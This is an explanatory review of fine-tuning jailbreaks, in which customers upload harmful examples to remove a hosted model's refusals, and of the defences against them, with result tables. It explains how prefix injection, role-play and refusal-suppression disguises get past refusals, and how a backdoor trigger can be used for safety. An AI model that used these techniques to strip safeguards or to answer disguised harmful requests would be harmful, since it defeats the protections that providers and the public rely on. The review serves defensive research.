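# Defending fine-tuned language models against disguised harmful requests: checks before and during generation

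## Fine-tuning services and the attacks made through them

In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads training data, and the provider trains a language model on it and then runs the resulting model. Businesses use these services to adapt a general model to a specific task, such as sorting news stories by topic or writing in a fixed format. But if a customer includes examples of harmful requests that receive full answers, training on them can make the model stop refusing such requests. Researchers call this a fine-tuning jailbreak, or harmful fine-tuning. Most defences rely on examples of harmful requests asked in plain words, and many fail when the customer disguises a request in a way those examples did not include.

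### How a model writes, refuses and changes

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. With x for the request and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

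P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, including its own earlier tokens, so the first few words of an answer strongly affect the rest. An answer tends to continue as a refusal if it opens with an apology, and as help if it opens with agreement.

In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens and takes a weighted mix of their values. The earlier keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the server stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, NeurIPS 2025) also uses this cache to ask the model about a request. After processing the request, the server can append a short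 question about it, read the next-token probabilities, and then generate the answer from the cached request without the question. The only added computation is for processing the short question.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities. In supervised training, each example pairs a request with a desired answer, and the procedure lowers a loss, −Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), which falls as the desired tokens become more probable. For safety training, the provider pairs harmful requests with refusals. In the threat model of *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a customer instead uploads harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and the same procedure makes compliance more probable. Providers also train models on scores. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a version for customers, in which a grader scores each candidate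 answer and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With either method, further training can undo safety training by making refusals improbable again.

Fine-tuning is such further training, on a comparatively small set of examples. Adjusting every weight is expensive, so many practitioners use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W as it stands and learns a correction to it:

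W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here B has only r columns and A only r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 32, the correction has about 262,000 numbers, 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W. Jiang and Pan use r = 32 and α = 4, and Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says its service uses LoRA. A small correction can still change behaviour a great deal, and LoRA has been enough to remove refusals.

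### Who controls what

The provider carries out the alignment stage, which is the safety training done before any customer is involved, and later runs the fine-tuned model on its own machines. The customer chooses what data to upload and what requests to send later, but never receives the weights. In the process described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, starts a training job, and then sends requests to the finished model by its identifier.

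*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes four kinds of attacker access: tampering with someone else's training data, reading and editing the weights directly, publishing a poisoned LoRA adapter for others to download, and uploading data through a service's interface while seeing only the model's outputs. An attacker needs only the last kind to jailbreak a hosted model through fine-tuning.

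Whether a model is downloadable or available only through a service determines which defences make sense. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model with their own software, so an attacker can leave out any check on requests or answers. On a service, the check runs on the provider's machines, and the customer has to get past it. Jiang and Pan therefore claim that their method suits any model whose provider controls both how it is aligned and how it is run. But most of their experiments use downloadable models (LLaMA-2-7B, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct) as stand-ins for a hosted one. This is a fair way to measure the defence, but the defence would not protect against someone who downloads these models and fine-tunes them at home.

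Customers can control some of the fine-tuning process, although Nguyen and colleagues assume that the provider has full control. Microsoft lets customers set the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment to the weights. Customers can therefore choose settings that change the model more than the defaults would. The attack in Jiang and Pan's main experiments runs for 20 passes, but at a low learning rate of 0.00001, a fiftieth of the rate in the alignment stage.

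### What a handful of examples can do

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can undo safety training. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the experiments. The researchers first trained two models on explicitly harmful examples. Ten examples overrode many of the safeguards in both, and the training cost $0.20 through OpenAI's interface. The models then complied with kinds of harmful requests that the examples had not covered, and the researchers inferred that the training had removed a general restraint instead of teaching specific harmful behaviours. In another experiment, they wrote examples that pushed the model towards doing as the user asks but were not explicitly harmful and were not flagged by moderation tools. Training on between 10 and 100 of these also produced a jailbroken model.

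Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the user has no harmful intent. In their review of earlier work, Jiang and Pan report significant losses of safety after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and on BookCorpus, a collection of book text.

Ten examples is also the smallest upload that OpenAI and Microsoft accept. Microsoft tells customers that so few will not noticeably influence the model's responses. The 2023 result suggests that they can affect refusals, at least for the models of that time, though Microsoft's advice may be good for teaching a model a task.

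Later work has mostly confirmed the finding, with some qualifications. Jiang and Pan fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on news-sorting data with 10% harmful examples. The share of disguised harmful requests that led to a harmful output rose from 15.0% to 54.0%. Nguyen and colleagues held the harmful share at 20% and varied the size of the upload. More data improved accuracy on the customer's task but worsened safety, which is a problem for providers because honest customers want to upload more. In a 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, attack success depended strongly on the model and did not rise steadily with its size, and attacks that edit the weights directly had become much less effective on modern open models. As in the earlier work, purely benign examples could still compromise the safety of models trained to follow instructions.

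### Disguised requests

Unlike a fine-tuning jailbreak, which changes the model, a disguise changes the request. A disguise template is fixed text that an attacker wraps around a harmful request to keep the model from refusing it. A harmful request without a template is called a direct request. Jiang and Pan test three kinds of template.

In prefix injection, the attacker supplies an opening that agrees to the request, either by placing it at the start of the answer or by telling the model to begin with it. This exploits the product of probabilities above, since a refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening. In role play, the attacker assigns the model a persona with no restrictions and asks for that persona's answer. In refusal suppression, the attacker sets style rules that forbid the usual wording of refusals.

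The customer in these experiments uses the template both in the harmful examples of the upload and in the requests sent afterwards. By default the upload has 1,000 examples, of which 900 come from a legitimate task and 100 are disguised harmful requests with answers, a poison ratio of 10%. "Unseen template" means only that the template is absent from the provider's alignment data, which contain direct requests only. The fine-tuned model has trained on the template many times before the test, which makes the test harder than one that sends disguised requests to a model that has not been fine-tuned. Figures from the two kinds of test should not be treated as equivalent when comparing papers.

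### Two measures, and what they miss

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that lead to an output judged harmful, so a lower rate is safer. Task accuracy is the share of test examples from the customer's legitimate task that the fine-tuned model gets right. Jiang and Pan measure task accuracy on SST2 (classifying film reviews as favourable or not), AGNews (sorting news stories by topic) and GSM8K (solving school mathematics problems in words).

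A provider wants a low attack success rate without reducing task accuracy. It needs to measure both, because a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but be useless.

Attack success rate and task accuracy have limits even when used together. A moderation model, rather than a person, decides which outputs count as harmful, so its errors affect the attack success rate. Task accuracy reveals a false refusal, the rejection of a harmless request, only when the request involves a film review, a news story or a maths problem. Few of those resemble harmful requests, so a defence could refuse a nurse's question about overdoses without changing either measure.

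### Who still offers fine-tuning, and what they screen

OpenAI, whose interface figured in the 2023 experiments, is winding down its fine-tuning service. According to its schedule of retirements, OpenAI closed the self-serve platform on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until their base models retire, which for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both is January 14, 2027. The service was also well behind OpenAI's newest models. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* listed only the GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025.

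In May 2026, Microsoft's Foundry platform offered a longer list of models for fine-tuning: the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, GPT-5 in a private preview, and four models with public weights (Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b). For those four, a check on Microsoft's servers protects little beyond Microsoft's own service, for the reason already given. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also remained open to fine-tuning through the cloud platforms Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock, according to a post on OpenAI's withdrawal by Tessl, a software vendor. A vendor's post is weak evidence of what other companies offer, but fine-tuning services seem to be moving to other providers more than disappearing.

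In the March 2025 version of *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft announced extra steps to detect harmful content in both the training data and the tuned model's outputs. If a customer pauses a fine-tuning job on an OpenAI model, Microsoft releases the intermediate model only after safety evaluations. For models that customers reach through its serverless interface, Microsoft also screens requests and outputs in real time for certain categories of harm if content filtering is switched on.

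Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that the company inspects both the training data and the finished model, and that these checks sometimes obstruct honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected as unsafe a training file that the customer considered entirely clean. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer's finished model failed OpenAI's safety tests, although a model trained on the same data had passed them before. A reply said that OpenAI had since rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. These are individual accounts, and outsiders cannot check the files.

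Screening uploaded data cannot fully protect a model, however careful the filter. In the 2023 experiments that Stanford HAI described, moderation tools passed the examples that were not explicitly harmful, and fine-tuning on them still broke the safeguards. If even benign data can weaken refusals, a file with no harmful examples may still make a model unsafe.

### Where defences act

Researchers classify defences by the stage at which the provider intervenes. Alignment-stage defences harden the model before any customer's data arrive. The provider does this work only once, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that such protection is static and may fail under many training steps or a large learning rate. Fine-tuning-stage defences alter the customer's training job, for instance by mixing safety examples into the uploaded data. Nguyen and colleagues add a class of defences that repair the model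 after the job has finished. Inference-stage defences act on the request, the answer or both while the model runs, which adds work every time. Some systems combine stages, which usually makes them more complex.

The boundaries between stages are loose, and a defence built for one stage may do little against an attack at another. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that defences built for a single stage rarely worked against attacks from other stages.

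Jiang and Pan propose that the model judge the request before it answers (a pre-generation check) and judge its own partial answer while it writes (a mid-generation check). Both checks run at inference, on the provider's machines. But the model learns to make them during the alignment stage, and the customer's data later changes the same weights.

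## Defences trained into the model, and their results on disguised requests

Jiang and Pan compared their checks with five earlier defences from 2024 and 2025. Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster change the alignment stage so that the model is more likely to keep refusing harmful requests after training on the customer's data. BackdoorAlign adds safety examples to the customer's training job. PTST changes the standing instructions sent with each request. None of the five inspects requests or answers while the tuned model runs, so safety depends on whether that model still refuses.

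### Hardening the model before the customer's data arrive

The alignment-stage methods can be described with two losses, both functions of the model's weights θ. L_align(θ) is the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, so it is low when the model refuses reliably. L_harm(θ) is the loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, so it is low when the model complies readily. Ordinary safety training lowers L_align. Fine-tuning on harmful examples uploaded by a customer lowers L_harm, and the model refuses less reliably.

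Vaccine and RepNoise also work on the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers, one list per token, that each layer passes to the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which shifts the hidden states the model computes for the same text.

Huang, Hu and Liu presented Vaccine at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. The method trains the model to refuse even when something disturbs its hidden states, in the hope that refusals will then survive the shift that harmful fine-tuning causes. Its objective is:

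min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_align(θ, ε) ]

ε is a disturbance added to the hidden states, ‖ε‖ is its size, and ρ is the largest size allowed. L_align(θ, ε) is the loss on refusals under this disturbance. The inner maximum finds the disturbance that raises this loss most, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights θ so that the model still refuses.

Each training step therefore takes two passes. The first finds the direction in which a small change to the hidden states would raise the loss fastest. The second adds a disturbance of size ρ in that direction and computes the weight update from the result. The extra pass roughly doubles the work. Nguyen and colleagues timed Vaccine's alignment stage on LLaMA-2-7B at 1.98 hours, compared with 1.00 hour for ordinary safety training.

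RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues also presented at NeurIPS in 2024, tries to remove what the attacker wants to recover. A model that has learned to refuse may still hold a good deal of information about harmful subjects in its hidden states, and a few examples can be enough to bring it back into use. RepNoise pushes those states towards random noise. Without its auxiliary terms, the objective is:

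min over θ of [ L_align(θ) + β · D(H_θ, N) ]

H_θ is the distribution of the model's hidden states on harmful content, and N is a distribution of random noise. D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and β sets how much that distance counts relative to the refusal loss. During training, the provider runs harmful examples through the model, compares the resulting hidden states with noise, and changes the weights to bring the two closer. If this succeeds, a customer who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples has to teach it the material almost from scratch.

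Booster, by Huang and colleagues (presented at the ICLR conference in 2025), rehearses the attack. At each step of safety training, the provider works out what one step of harmful fine-tuning would do to the model and penalises the model for how much it would learn from that step:

min over θ of [ L_align(θ) + λ · ( L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − η·g/‖g‖) ) ]

The gradient g = ∇L_harm(θ) points in the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest, so a step against it makes compliance more probable. Dividing by ‖g‖ fixes the step's length at η. The difference in the inner brackets is the fall in harmful loss from this step, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the simulated step lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.2, the penalty is 0.8λ. If it lowers the loss only to 2.9, the penalty is 0.1λ. Training reduces the penalty, so it pushes the weights towards the second case. The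 provider uses the simulated step only to measure how easily an attacker could make progress, then discards it.

This rehearsal makes training slower. Nguyen and colleagues measured 5.09 hours for Booster's alignment stage, five times as long as ordinary safety training, though the stage is run only once.

In all three objectives, the losses are averages over harmful examples that the provider has collected. If those examples contain only direct requests, no term measures how the model responds to disguised ones, so any protection against disguises would have to be a side effect of training on direct requests.

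### A secret trigger and a change of instructions

BackdoorAlign (Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) uses the mechanism of a backdoor attack for safety. In a backdoor attack, someone trains a model to behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input, and then to misbehave. In BackdoorAlign, the provider puts a secret string in front of safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals. It mixes these examples into the customer's data and trains on the mixture, so that the model associates the string with refusing harmful requests. Once the model is in use, the provider adds the string to every request. Customers never see the string, so they cannot include it in any harmful training examples of their own.

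*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" (PTST), which requires no new training method. Many providers put a safety prompt before each request, a standing instruction to be helpful but safe. PTST leaves this prompt out during fine-tuning and adds it when the model is in use.

PTST means fine-tuning a model without a safety prompt and adding the prompt in use, whereas developers usually keep the format the same in both. Lyu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on the GSM8K maths problems and then sending it 400 direct harmful requests. The attack success rate was 18.08% with the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and use, 11.00% with no safety prompt in either, and 1.08% with the prompt in use only. Before fine-tuning, the model with its safety prompt had complied with none of the requests. Maths accuracy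 was 30.00% under PTST, against 33.51% with the prompt in both. These results fit the explanation that fine-tuning weakens safety most on inputs that look like the training inputs, so changing the format avoids much of the damage.

These results are for a milder threat than a fine-tuning jailbreak. The person who fine-tunes the model is honest and uses harmless data, and the attacker can only send requests afterwards. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Jiang and Pan used a different judge, so the percentages cannot be compared directly with theirs.

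Within that milder setting, Lyu and colleagues also tested requests that go beyond plain wording. One test used an attack that automatically searches for text that makes a model comply. After fine-tuning without the safety prompt, this attack succeeded 36.67% of the time if the prompt was also absent in use, and 15.00% of the time if it was present. Before fine-tuning, the corresponding rates were 4.00% and 2.00%. PTST therefore prevented more than half of the successful attacks, but the model remained much less safe than before fine-tuning.

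In another test, they wrote 100 requests that mixed maths problems with harmful requests. The original model resisted almost all of them. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, it complied with many, even when the training data included safety examples, because those examples did not cover requests phrased this way. PTST again reduced compliance. These results are early evidence that safety examples protect mainly against the kinds of request they contain, and that changing the prompt can give some protection against other kinds, at least when the fine-tuning data are harmless.

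### The five defences on LLaMA-2-7B

Jiang and Pan gave the five defences a harder test, in which the customer is the attacker. The alignment data contained 2,500 direct harmful requests with harmful answers, 2,500 with refusals, and 5,000 harmless requests from Alpaca with ordinary answers. The customer's default upload contained 10% harmful examples in an unseen template, and the rest came from SST2, AGNews or GSM8K. In the direct condition, the customer used no template. None of the harmful requests in the upload or the test appeared in the alignment data.

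The comparison has two baselines: the model without added safety training, and the model after ordinary safety training, which only lowers the refusal loss. The second baseline is more useful because a provider that used none of the five defences would still use ordinary safety training.

Attack success rates on LLaMA-2-7B, in per cent, averaged over the three tasks:

| Defence | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
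|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 78.8 | 82.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary safety training | 38.8 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 60.2 |
| RepNoise | 36.3 | 75.2 | 44.8 | 58.7 |
| Vaccine | 25.7 | 71.0 | 32.2 | 53.7 |
| Booster | 3.5 | 63.6 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| BackdoorAlign | 36.2 | 79.0 | 48.8 | 60.9 |
| PTST | 27.8 | 78.4 | 42.2 | 55.4 |

Booster shows the gap between direct and disguised requests most clearly. It cuts the success rate on direct requests from 38.8% to 3.5%, but the rate is 63.6% under prefix injection and above 50% under the other two templates. A provider who tested only direct requests would greatly overestimate how well Booster works.

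The other four defences are weak even on direct requests. Under prefix injection, BackdoorAlign and PTST perform about as well as ordinary safety training, and RepNoise is only three points better. The results for these four reflect the difficulty of protecting a model whose customer is training it to comply more than they reflect the effect of disguises.

On this model, average accuracy over the three tasks is similar for all five defences and ordinary safety training, staying between 63.4% and 65.5% across all templates.

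Vaccine retains most of its protection against role play, a template not seen in training. The attack success rate rises from 25.7% on direct requests to 32.2%, compared with a rise from 38.8% to 58.9% for ordinary safety training. The increase is small in every task: from 37.5% to 43.3% on SST2, from 27.1% to 35.8% on AGNews, and from 12.4% to 17.6% on GSM8K. This may be because Vaccine trains the model to refuse while its hidden states are disturbed, and a role-play frame also alters those states. But the other two templates alter them as well, and they raise the rate to 71.0% and 53.7%. The resistance therefore seems specific to role play, where the model still complies with almost a third of the requests.

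Booster outperforms Vaccine by 22 points on direct requests but trails it by 18 points on role play. The ranking on direct requests is therefore a poor predictor of the ranking on disguised ones.

Averages over the three tasks also obscure the effect of the customer's legitimate data. With ordinary safety training, role play succeeds 70.4% of the time when the rest of the upload is film reviews, and 39.0% when it is maths problems. The success rate of prefix injection changes much less, from 80.3% to 74.6%. An attacker could choose whichever legitimate task helps most, so the highest of the three figures may be more relevant to a provider than the mean.

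### Two further models

Jiang and Pan repeated the test on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their developers had already trained these models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, whereas LLaMA-2-7B is a base model without that training. For these two models, "No added safety training" in the tables below therefore means that they had only their developers' safety training.

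On Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, again in per cent and averaged over the tasks:

| Defence | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 52.0 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 19.5 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 55.5 |
| RepNoise | 21.6 | 67.0 | 39.5 | 58.6 |
| Vaccine | 14.1 | 55.8 | 21.4 | 40.3 |
| Booster | 42.2 | 60.2 | 55.6 | 68.9 |
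| BackdoorAlign | 11.7 | 59.7 | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| PTST | 18.8 | 64.1 | 22.6 | 42.9 |

The figure used here for RepNoise under prefix injection, 67.0%, is the average across the three tasks. The paper's summary table gives 64.6%, which is the result for AGNews alone.

On LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Defence | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 71.4 | 75.9 | 73.7 | 69.3 |
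| Ordinary safety training | 33.7 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 62.1 |
| RepNoise | 38.8 | 60.8 | 47.9 | 66.6 |
| Vaccine | 20.8 | 53.8 | 38.6 | 47.7 |
| Booster | 31.3 | 56.5 | 49.2 | 51.8 |
| BackdoorAlign | 43.7 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 64.9 |
| PTST | 31.0 | 51.9 | 50.9 | 64.8 |

Under prefix injection, ordinary safety training alone does better than all five defences on both models. On Qwen it scores 42.5%, against 55.8% for Vaccine, the best of the five (lower is better). This is easy to miss because the paper's summary mainly compares the five with the paper's own method.

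The template's form differs between models, which may explain part of the difference from LLaMA-2-7B. For that base model, the template puts the agreeing words at the start of the answer, so the model only has to continue from them. For the two chat models, the request includes an instruction to write those words, but the model has to produce them itself, which gives a model with ordinary safety training a chance to decline.

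Vaccine resists role play better on Qwen, where the rate rises from 14.1% to 21.4%, than on LLaMA-3.2, where it rises from 20.8% to 38.6%. It has the lowest rates of the five for role play and refusal suppression on both models, but it reduces task accuracy. On LLaMA-3.2 its average accuracy is about 74%, compared with about 78% for ordinary safety training.

### Booster's failure on Qwen

On Qwen, Booster fails even on undisguised harmful requests. These succeed 42.2% of the time, more than twice the rate with ordinary safety training. On LLaMA-2-7B, they succeed 3.5% of the time with Booster.

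Booster's safety training seems to have barely changed Qwen before it reached the customer. Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen's average accuracy on the customer's tasks from 79.5% to 73.6%, whereas accuracy with Booster was 79.7%, practically the same as with no added safety training. Booster's attack success rates are also close to those of the model without added safety training, and are higher under refusal suppression.

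Booster's results may vary between models because of the length of training. Jiang and Pan ran the alignment stage for 20 passes through the data on LLaMA-2-7B, 5 on Qwen and 3 on LLaMA-3.2. Booster did very well on LLaMA-2-7B and failed on Qwen. On LLaMA-3.2, its result on direct requests was only about two points better than that of ordinary training. The models also differ in size, design and earlier training, so comparing these three cannot show whether the length of training is the cause. The penalty strength λ might also need a different value for each model.

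Other measurements suggest that Booster is probably not incompatible with the Qwen family in general. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on Qwen-2-7B, an older and larger model, with 20 passes of safety training and twice the share of harmful examples in the upload. Direct requests succeeded 3.21% of the time, averaged over SST2, AGNews and GSM8K. They also found that Booster needs a lot of data. On LLaMA-2-7B, the average success rate fell from 39.34% with 1,000 alignment examples to 24.99% with 2,500 and 13.08% with 4,972. Jiang and Pan used 2,500 harmful requests with refusals, which is near the low end of that range.

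Jiang and Pan also ran Qwen on multiple-choice questions in high-school chemistry, and Booster again did badly, with 53.2% on direct requests. This result adds little if both tests started from the same safety-trained model, because a poor alignment run would affect every task that followed.

The Qwen result is thus weak evidence against Booster itself, but stronger evidence that Booster is hard to set up. This difficulty matters to a provider who has to repeat the setup for each new model.

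### How firm the comparison is

Some of the failures under prefix injection have little to do with harmful examples in the customer's data. Jiang and Pan also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on AGNews data containing nothing harmful, then sent harmful requests in the prefix-injection template. The requests succeeded 70.3% of the time with ordinary safety training, 70.8% with Vaccine, 72.3% with both BackdoorAlign and PTST, 76.4% with Booster and 77.9% with RepNoise. Booster's rate was lower, at 66.2%, when 10% of the training examples were harmful. For this template on this model, the attack's success was therefore mostly due to the disguise, and an honest customer's model would have been just as vulnerable to anyone able to send it requests. Defences designed to reduce the effect of harmful training data have little to counteract in such a case.

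The ranking of the defences also changes with the starting model. Jiang and Pan tested only AGNews on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the version of LLaMA-2 that Meta had already trained for safety. RepNoise was the strongest of the five defences on direct requests, allowing 3.4%. Booster was the strongest on role play, allowing 23.3% compared with Vaccine's 39.9%, whereas Vaccine had done better than Booster on the base model. Every defence still allowed at least 48% under prefix injection and 58% under refusal suppression. Such high rates recur across the experiments far more consistently than any ranking of the defences.

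The baseline for ordinary safety training can vary widely between laboratories. Nguyen and colleagues tested one setting that closely matches Jiang and Pan's: LLaMA-2-7B, GSM8K, 10% harmful examples and direct requests. The two groups got fairly similar results for the defences. With Vaccine, 13.07% of attacks succeeded in one test and 12.4% in the other, and with Booster, 2.91% and 4.3%. With ordinary safety training, the rates differed by about a factor of two, at 15.59% and 32.3%. Vaccine therefore improves little on the first baseline but prevents most of the attacks that succeed under the second. The judge is unlikely to be the cause, since both groups used the same moderation model, but their alignment data and test requests differed.

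Vaccine also seems to lose its advantage as the share of harmful data grows. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, it did slightly better than ordinary training at 10% harmful data, the same at 20% and slightly worse at 25%. Over four tasks at 20%, Vaccine averaged 40.86% and ordinary training 33.57%.

The same group reports a fault in the data behind earlier papers, including those on RepNoise and Booster. The harmful requests used for safety training, the simulated attack and the final test partly overlapped, and a defence can look better than it is if its training included some of the test requests. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by building three separate sets, and Jiang and Pan also kept their alignment requests apart from the rest. Nguyen and colleagues average most results over three runs, but Jiang and Pan give one figure per setting with no margin of error, so gaps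 of two or three points in the tables above may be due to chance.

### Antibody

Defences from 2026 have much lower reported attack success rates than Booster or Vaccine, though mostly on direct requests. Nguyen and colleagues base their Antibody method on Booster's penalty but interpret it differently. If one training step on harmful data barely lowers the loss on that data, the loss is nearly flat around the current weights. Harmful examples then produce small gradients, so they change the weights little during the customer's training job.

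Antibody recalculates the strength of its penalty at every step, whereas Booster keeps it constant. The strength drops to zero if the ordinary refusal update already flattens the harmful loss enough. Otherwise, it is just large enough to guarantee some flattening. Used with Booster alone, this change lowered the success rate on AGNews from 15.88% to 8.97%.

Small harmful gradients can still add up over many steps, so Antibody also intervenes in the customer's training job. For each uploaded example it compares two probabilities:

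r = log [ P(y | x) / P(y_ref | x) ]

Here x is the request, y is the answer that the customer supplied, and y_ref is a generic refusal. A safety-trained model should find the refusal more likely than a harmful answer, which makes r low. For a maths problem with a correct solution, r should be high. Training handles the examples in batches of B, and each example i in the batch receives the weight

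w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / [ exp(r_1/τ) + … + exp(r_B/τ) ]

where τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. The weights in a batch add up to 1, and examples with low scores contribute little to the update. No one has to label the customer's data or set a threshold, because the model's own tendency to refuse does the sorting. To keep that tendency alive during the job, Antibody adds a further term to the alignment stage. It simulates a harmful training step, as Booster does, and then trains the shifted model to give generic refusals.

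On LLaMA-2-7B with GSM8K and 20% harmful examples, ordinary safety training allowed 23.94% of attacks. The adaptive penalty lowered this to 13.02%, the weights then lowered it to 4.44%, and the refusal term to 1.24%. Task accuracy rose over the same sequence from 10.90% to 15.07%, perhaps because the harmful examples no longer interfered with learning the maths. Antibody did worse on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions on which the model trained for 100 passes. It allowed 24.18% of attacks there, more than twice the rate of Lisa, a rival method that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples. This raised Antibody's average over four tasks to 7.04%, which was still the lowest in the comparison.

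All these rates come from 699 direct harmful questions, and Nguyen and colleagues tested no disguise template. Their closest test of unfamiliar attack data was an upload with 100 harmful examples from a different collection, also not wrapped in a template. The scores r stayed clearly lower for these than for the harmless examples.

The formula for r may fail on disguised requests. It separates harmful examples from harmless ones only if the model assigns a high probability to refusing the harmful ones, and disguise templates are designed to make refusal unlikely. When P(y_ref | x) is small, r rises, so a disguised harmful example could receive as large a weight as a harmless one. Whether this happens would depend on how strongly the model still tends to refuse under the template. After ordinary safety training, the base LLaMA-2-7B kept rather little of that tendency under Jiang and Pan's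 three templates, though Antibody's alignment stage is stronger than ordinary safety training.

### Buffer-and-Reinforce

The Buffer-and-Reinforce method in *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes the gradients from harmful examples small by temporarily lowering the loss on those examples. Booster and Antibody also produce small gradients, but they do so by keeping that loss high and flat. Lowering the loss works because a model that already complies with harmful requests learns almost nothing from further harmful examples.

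The provider prepares two LoRA corrections in advance and reuses them for every customer. It trains the first, BufferLoRA, on harmful requests with harmful answers, which jailbreaks the model while BufferLoRA is attached. It trains the second, ReinforceLoRA, to make the jailbroken model refuse again, mixing in harmless examples so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. When a customer's data arrive, the provider attaches BufferLoRA, freezes it, and trains a separate correction, UserLoRA, for that customer. It then removes BufferLoRA, which also removes the jailbreak.

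In the last step, the provider merges ReinforceLoRA into the customer's model:

W_final = W + ½ · [ W_U + (I − c·QQᵀ) · W_R ]

W is the original weight matrix, W_U the customer's correction and W_R the safety correction. Q describes the directions in the layer's output that the customer's correction uses, I is the identity matrix, and c sets how strongly the merge removes those directions from W_R. Removing them keeps the safety correction from overwriting the customer's correction. It raised task accuracy from 74.0% to 77.5%, but it also raised the attack success rate from 4.7% to 8.4%.

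With Buffer-and-Reinforce, the attack success rate barely depends on how much harmful material the customer uploads. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, it stayed between 8.1% and 8.8% as the share of harmful examples ranged from zero to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning led to a rate of 33.0% with clean GSM8K data and 75.2% with 10% harmful examples. The buffer must be trained thoroughly, because the final rate was 20.8% when Ham and colleagues trained both corrections on only 100 examples. The service must also keep BufferLoRA secure, since it can be used to jailbreak the provider's own model.

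Ham and colleagues leave Vaccine, Booster and similar methods out of their main comparison because these methods redo the alignment stage and are hard to apply to the already safety-trained models that providers start from. Jiang and Pan's results on Qwen and LLaMA-3.2 give that objection some support.

The main experiments use BeaverTails requests, which are direct. Ham and colleagues take the provider's harmful examples from one collection and the customer's from another, so the defence has to cope with unfamiliar harmful content. Disguised requests pose a different problem. Removing BufferLoRA returns the model roughly to the safety it had before the upload. Any further improvement has to come from ReinforceLoRA, which learned refusals from the provider's collection of harmful requests. If the original model already complies with a disguised request, as Jiang and Pan's LLaMA-2-7B did under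 prefix injection even after a harmless upload, keeping harmful data out of the customer's correction will not make it refuse.

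## Why a learned refusal does not carry over to a new disguise

Researchers have given three explanations for why models fail to refuse disguised requests: gaps in safety training, a conflict between refusing and following instructions, and the place in the text where the model settles whether to refuse. The explanations overlap, and each fits some disguises better than others. Most of the evidence comes from models that no hostile customer has fine-tuned, so it mainly concerns the effect of a disguise alone.

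### Narrow coverage and competing instructions

In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations that later papers still cite. The first is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read prose, code and many languages from a huge amount of text, but it learns to refuse from far fewer examples, most of them plain questions, so it can understand and answer kinds of request that its refusal training never covered. The second is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request in which following the instructions means not refusing.

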